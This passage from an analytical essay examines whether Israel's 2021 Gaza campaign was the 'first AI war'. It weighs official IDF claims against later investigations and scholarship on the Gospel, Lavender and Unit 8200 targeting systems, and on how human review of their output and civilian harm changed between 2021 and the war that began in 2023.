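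Few people would call that AI today. But even if the term covers only machine learning, the United States used it in combat before Israel did. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, and by the end of that year American analysts were using it in the campaign against Islamic State. That was more than three years before the Gaza conflict, and Maven did much the same job as the Israeli programs that searched aerial images for launchers.

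Two wars in 2020 have weaker claims to be the first AI war. In Libya, a UN report described an attack by an armed autonomous drone on forces allied to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Dunhill (2021), in *First "AI War"*, summarised it as the first time an AI-guided drone had identified and "possibly attacked" people without human input. If the drone did attack them, it had more independence than anything the IDF described in May 2021, but the attack was one incident in a long civil war. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour, and they probably did more to decide that war than the Gospel did to decide Israel's. But people flew most of the important drones by remote control, so the conflict has a much better claim to be a drone war than an AI war.

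Dunhill's article, from July 2021, also claimed that Israel had used a swarm of AI-guided drones in Gaza that May, thought to be the first used in combat. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, whereas the programs in the original "AI war" story analysed intelligence and alerted troops. The article combined the two claims under one headline. Arthur Holland, of the UN's disarmament research institute, thought the drones probably fell far short of the large, intelligent swarms that might one day disrupt warfare, though they were a step up in autonomy if confirmed. The OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time*, an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, omits that caution, describing the drones as fully autonomous and blaming them for numerous deaths. The swarm may have been the first used in combat, but that would not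 show that the intelligence programs were also a first.

Israel has a better case if "AI war" means a campaign that used AI throughout. By its own account, the IDF used AI to build target lists before the fighting, find launchers during it and warn troops in the field. Nobody has documented an earlier campaign with that range of uses. But armies keep such uses secret, and the United States has not published enough about Maven's early years for a fair comparison. Israel's use of AI may also have been more limited than the IDF's account suggests, since the Gospel was on its first trial and most of the targets dated from before the war.

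The third possible meaning, a war that AI decided, does not fit May 2021. Both sides claimed victory, Hamas kept control of Gaza and most of its rockets, and Israel's complete command of the air did not depend on AI.

### Later "first AI wars"

Some commentators have since called other wars the first AI war, including the one in Ukraine. Kahn and colleagues list three systems used there, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, that combine battlefield data and offer recommendations. Ukraine has used AI for years against an enemy with a large army and air defences. If an AI war has to test the technology against a capable opponent, the war in Ukraine fits the term better than an 11-day air campaign over Gaza.

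More surprisingly, a former senior IDF officer has also given the title to a later war. In an interview that appears to date from 2025, he told The Jerusalem Post that the world's first AI war was the one Israel was then fighting in Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran. The newspaper called him a key architect of the IDF's digital transformation, which was well under way by 2021. It noted that the IDF had already called Guardian of the Walls the first AI war.

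The former officer said that AI models that 300 people had worked on produced 400 new targets on some days, and that the IDF hit half of them the same day. Kochavi had claimed 100 new targets a day for 2021. The former officer also said that algorithms drove 80% of Israeli strikes during the ground war in Lebanon, and that at least 5,000 more soldiers would have died without these capabilities. He gave no basis for the last figure, and he had reason to rate the system highly because he helped build it. That makes it more telling that he called the later war the first AI war, even though much of his work was already in use in 2021.

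In *Artificial Intelligence in the Iran War Established a New Standard*, Lt. Col. Ryan Gity (2025), a veteran of Israel's defence research directorate, called the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025 the first large-scale conflict in which AI was "indispensable". By this even stricter definition, Guardian of the Walls was too small or needed AI too little to qualify. Gity added that people still had to approve every strike.

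Ynetnews gave the title of first AI war to the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026. Much of the attention went to the American Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven. Kahn and colleagues write that it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, two thirds as many as Israel struck in its entire 2021 campaign. But they had far more aircraft and a much larger country to bomb, so this comparison, like the one between 2014 and 2021, cannot show how much the software contributed.

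## What insiders, journalists and scholars found later

In 2021 Israeli officers described their targeting software as an achievement, and most people who wrote about it agreed. On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. Israel then began a much longer and deadlier war in Gaza, and journalists returned to the officers' earlier statements. In November 2023 an investigation into Israel's bombing of family homes cited Aviv Kochavi's boast, made that June, of 100 new targets a day.

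### The Gospel and the "power targets"

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call, drew on seven anonymous current and former members of Israeli intelligence, including people from military intelligence and the air force who had taken part in operations in Gaza. One, who had worked in the Targets Directorate, compared it to a factory whose staff had no time to look deeply into a target and felt judged by how many they produced. A former intelligence officer said a person looked over each target before an attack but did not have to spend long on it. The sources said the Gospel recommended attacks on the homes of suspected militants, including junior ones. The IDF replied that it attacks military targets and not civilians, and that Hamas places its fighters and weapons in civilian buildings.

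Most of this testimony is about the war that began in 2023, but some of it covers May 2021. +972 Magazine reported that Israel struck nine high-rise buildings that month as "power targets", which its sources described as towers and public buildings that the army destroys so that civilians will put pressure on Hamas. They said al-Jalaa tower, the media building, was one. A security source said the army sometimes found something connected to Hamas in a tower and could have hit it with more accurate weapons, but brought the towers down partly to give Israelis a "victory image". Planners assumed that everyone would have left first, which fits JINSA's report that the tower strikes killed no civilians. If the sources are right, better intelligence about each tower would have changed little, because commanders chose the towers for their effect on the public.

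The same article mentions Haaretz's discovery that, during the 2021 operation, soldiers from the IDF Spokesperson's Unit used fake social media accounts to show Israelis the damage in Gaza. Nothing ties that unit to the phrase "AI war", but the IDF was clearly working to impress its own public.

Intelligence sources also told +972 Magazine that after ten days of fighting in 2021 the air force had no targets of military value left. The JINSA officers, however, had reported several hundred new targets in the second half of the conflict. Both accounts could be right if many of the new targets mattered little, or if the air force struck them as fast as analysts found them. In either case, the Targets Directorate had not clearly solved the target shortage it was meant to address.

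The magazine collected the number of targets Israel struck in each of its Gaza wars. Dividing by the length of each war gives a daily rate:

| War | Targets struck | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Israel hit more targets a day in 2012, before it had the Gospel, than in 2021, so the pace in 2021 is no evidence that the software worked. The comparison doesn't prove the software failed either, because the pace of a campaign also depends on how many aircraft fly and what commanders want to hit. The figure for 2014 also suggests that deaths per target roughly halved between 2014 and 2021, whereas JINSA's count implied a ninefold fall.

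### Lavender

+972 Magazine and Local Call published their second investigation on 3 April 2024, and the website Green Social Thought reposted it. The author, Yuval Abraham, interviewed six intelligence officers who had all served in the war then under way and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate human targets.

The sources described a program called Lavender, which learned the characteristics of known militants and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill a Hamas commander at home had to check evidence of the man's rank, find his address and find out when he was home. The list of such targets had a few dozen names. After 7 October, the sources said, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing this way, but it had not routinely tracked the junior ones. At its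 peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that 90% were correct. From then on, the sources said, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. A senior officer called B. said he spent 20 seconds on each name to make sure the target was a man. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man went home.

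If the 90% held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong, but it may well not have held. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they were short of targets, and people with lower scores were presumably more often innocent. The sources also described the check in two ways, as a test of "affiliation with Hamas" and as a test of membership in its military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also employs police and civil defence workers. According to a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender, the training data included some of those workers as "Hamas operatives".

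The IDF rejected the account in a reply to the Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. The Guardian's article, copied in the AI Incident Database, relies on the same witnesses as +972's, because +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

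The investigation is linked to 2021 by Colonel Yoav's talk at Tel Aviv University, from which +972 had obtained footage and slides. The slides illustrate his tool for finding people, which the IDF first used in May 2021. Yoav stressed that "people of flesh and blood" take the decisions. The tool sounds like Lavender, but the investigation doesn't establish that it was Lavender. So the IDF was already ranking people by resemblance in 2021, but nobody has shown that it bombed the homes of junior members on that basis.

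### Unit 8200 before October 2023

In December 2024 the Washington Post published its own investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The Post's reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained internal documents. Much of what they learned concerns the years before the war.

Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, three months before the conflict. Under him and other intelligence leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. An internal audit found that some Arabic-language programs missed important slang. Hamas members, for instance, often said "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and software could not distinguish this from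 the literal use. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm.

Two former commanders blamed the focus on AI for much of Israel's failure to foresee the October attack. They said junior analysts had lost direct access to senior commanders, and that an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's commanders in time. Both men were assigning blame for a disaster, and Sariel declined to comment. Their example also shows that the unit still had enough human expertise to find the plans, and that the failure came afterwards, when nobody senior listened. AI may have made commanders less willing to listen, but armies have also ignored good analysts for other reasons. The unit seems to have accepted part of the criticism. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* says it has reportedly been recruiting more Arabic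 speakers, some to evaluate the AI.

Blaise Misztal of JINSA, whom Israeli military intelligence briefed in 2021, told the Washington Post that all the senior commanders "wanted to talk about was 'the world's first AI war'". He is the first named person to report hearing the broad version of the phrase from officers. The Jerusalem Post's headline may therefore have been closer to what they were saying than the quotations in its article suggest. But Misztal was recalling conversations from three years earlier, and JINSA's report at the time cited only the Jerusalem Post for the phrase. He also remembered that the officers were confident they had a very good picture of what was happening inside Gaza.

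The Washington Post is less reliable on the conflict itself. It dates the fighting to June 2021 instead of May and, citing a talk by a Unit 8200 commander, claims that data science helped the IDF hit 450 targets. Israeli reports of what seems to be the same talk give a figure of 200 new targets.

### From "AI war" to "database"

The fullest official account is an IDF (2024) web page, last updated in October 2026, which confirms that the IDF first used the Gospel operationally in 2021. The program combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. According to the IDF, the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own".

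In 2021 Colonel Y. said that the system "alone" created hundreds of new targets in four days. +972 reported that in November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson was still describing the Gospel as a way to produce targets automatically and quickly. These statements can all be true if the officers were counting raw suggestions, but the 2021 achievement would then be smaller.

The military's statements about using AI to find people are much harder to reconcile. The IDF told the Guardian in 2024 that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". A year earlier, according to Israel Defense, Colonel Yoav had called his tool for finding people "one of the most significant tools we have built and are operating today". The IDF might have abandoned the tool by then, or it might not count ranking people by resemblance as prediction. It mentioned neither possibility in its reply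 to the Guardian.

On its web page, the IDF prefers the term "big data processing" to "artificial intelligence", and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel has likened its targeting software to a glorified Excel sheet. The IDF had a stake in both this description and the one it gave in 2021, but its audience had changed. In 2021 officers were addressing Israelis, allies and enemies, and had reason to make the technology sound powerful. By 2024 South Africa had accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice, and the IDF had strong reason to stress that people were in charge.

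### What anonymous witnesses can establish

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, about the war that began in 2023. The directors write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they had already published some of the testimony as articles, so adding up the witnesses from each investigation would probably count some people twice. Much of the evidence also comes through one journalist's contacts.

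The IDF answered that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. Three weeks later it issued a detailed rebuttal. According to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, it denied letting AI select targets and denied approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths. Shapiro (2026) reported another objection, summarized in the headline *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*. If the headline is accurate, this objection assumes that the witnesses did serve.

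The witnesses' anonymity is not suspicious in itself, since Israelis commit a crime if they describe military technology without permission. But it stops readers from judging what each witness was in a position to know. Still, B. can say how long he spent on each name, and a routine that several officers describe probably existed somewhere. Yoav's slides and the Washington Post's separate interviews support the claim that the IDF scored people.

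The witnesses cannot show how common the routines they described were across the army or how many people died because of a wrong score. The Washington Post reported that reviewing a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, far longer than the 20 seconds B. described, though the reviewers may have worked in different units or at different times. The six Lavender officers were describing the later war, so their testimony provides little evidence of how carefully analysts worked in May 2021. Usage logs might settle these questions, but only the IDF would have them.

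### Software, orders and responsibility

Tal Mimran, a former government adviser on targeting, and three colleagues defended the Gospel in an article for the Lieber Institute two months before the Lavender investigation. They thought critics who spoke of an assassination factory misunderstood both armies and AI, because commanders could reject anything the software recommended. They also wanted lawyers to review tools like the Gospel before armies use them. By the end of 2024, Mimran was telling the Washington Post that AI was a "game-changer" for pace but not for quality.

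Sylvia of RUSI doubted early in the war that the Gospel could do what reporters claimed. Such a program would have to judge the reliability of many kinds of data and assemble a finished target, which would put it far ahead of anything other armies used. Having people cross-check every result would also use up some of the time the program saved. Sylvia concluded that people had knowingly approved every strike and were responsible for the dead.

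Sylvia was more critical in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025), now arguing that the IDF was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it, and that the number of strikes suggested people did not meaningfully control every stage. The IDF still allowed no outside access to its systems, so this change of view rested largely on journalism and strike counts. The article also reports that Fire Factory, a program that works out munitions and timetables for air strikes, was first used in combat in 2021. AI may therefore have had a wider role in that campaign than the first newspaper reports described.

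Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* offers the most persuasive way to reconcile the two sides. He suggested that the IDF was describing how its tools should work, while the anonymous officers were describing how colleagues used them in the first weeks of the 2023 war. To support this, he noted that the IDF announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and guessed that about ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time. Each lawyer would then have had about 17 minutes per target. At the pace of May 2021, each would have had about an hour and three quarters. A review procedure that was adequate in 2021 could therefore have failed in 2023 even if no one had changed it.

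The number of lawyers is a guess, and the IDF had cleared some targets before the war. In a comment on the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that not every target needs a legal review and warned scholars to treat unnamed sources with extreme caution. Cox's warning also applies to much of the academic criticism, since most of it relies on the same few investigations.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, who researches international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, make a legal argument against the use of Lavender in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their paper on the program. Rehak says Lavender uses "positive-unlabelled learning", which starts from a small number of confirmed militants and scores everyone else by their statistical similarity to them. It has no confirmed civilians to learn from, a gap much like the missing records of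 rejected targets in 2021. Woodcock says everyone above the chosen score becomes a target, and the two conclude that using Lavender this way systematically violates humanitarian law. Their case is strong if the army really treated a score as sufficient, because similarity to a militant does not make someone a lawful target. If analysts investigated each person, as the IDF says, using the same software might be lawful. Human Rights Watch (2024) was more cautious, saying that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and risked violations.

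Other critics are more concerned with speed than with errors. Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, wrote in January 2024 of the "algorithmic intensification of military killing machines". Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing and that AI supplied the means. He says AI also made the bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. This explains why an army with lawyers might need long lists of targets even if its government did not care about them. His claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI is weaker. Armies destroyed whole cities long before computers, and in an exchange he quotes, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu tells the army to bring down buildings whether or not they are approved targets.

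*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) goes further and describes decisions to kill as delegated to opaque software. But even the officers who described Lavender said a person approved each name, however briefly. The paper also lists Iron Dome among the systems that reportedly choose targets in Gaza, though Iron Dome shoots down rockets.

In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, Neustein (2026) defends Lavender as a military necessity. She argues that Israel had hostages to rescue, enemies on several fronts and allies demanding a quick end to the war, so it could not spend years vetting targets by hand. She thinks that without AI, Israel would have flattened whole areas instead. But the army needed tens of thousands of names only because it had decided to target junior militants in their homes, and she does not explain why it had to. She also describes Lavender as turning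 intelligence into "actionable targets", which is closer to the critics' account than to the IDF's.

### What carried over from 2021

In the later war, Israel still used the Gospel and the Targets Directorate, and still wanted more targets. In both wars, the air force began with targets that the IDF had compiled beforehand, then turned to the Gospel for hundreds more as the list ran low.

That list was still shorter than the boasts of 2021 implied. According to Ben Daniel, the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, as many as in the whole 2021 campaign. When Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. At Kochavi's rate of 100 a day, the directorate would have found 5,000 in 50 days, and it had had more than two years. Either it could not keep up that pace in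 peacetime, or analysts and lawyers could not approve targets as quickly as the software suggested them.

The largest changes were in what commanders allowed. Israel hit nine power targets in 11 days in 2021 and 1,329 in the first five days of the later war. Residents said some of the later strikes came without warning. Mimran said the acceptable toll in 2014 was one civilian death for a senior militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers, said it was about 15 for a junior militant in the later war. Two people told the Washington Post that the army had also reduced the human evidence it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one.

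Commanders could have given those orders without AI, but the army could make little use of permission to bomb junior militants' homes unless it knew who the militants were. It reportedly used Lavender to identify them. In 2021 the IDF already had a program that could rank people in a similar way, but the only targets its officers described it finding in that campaign were commanders and specialist units. A security official who had worked on targets in earlier operations told +972 that in his time the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior members for bombing. He said his superiors did not always approve a strike on a house even when it would have killed no more than five civilians.
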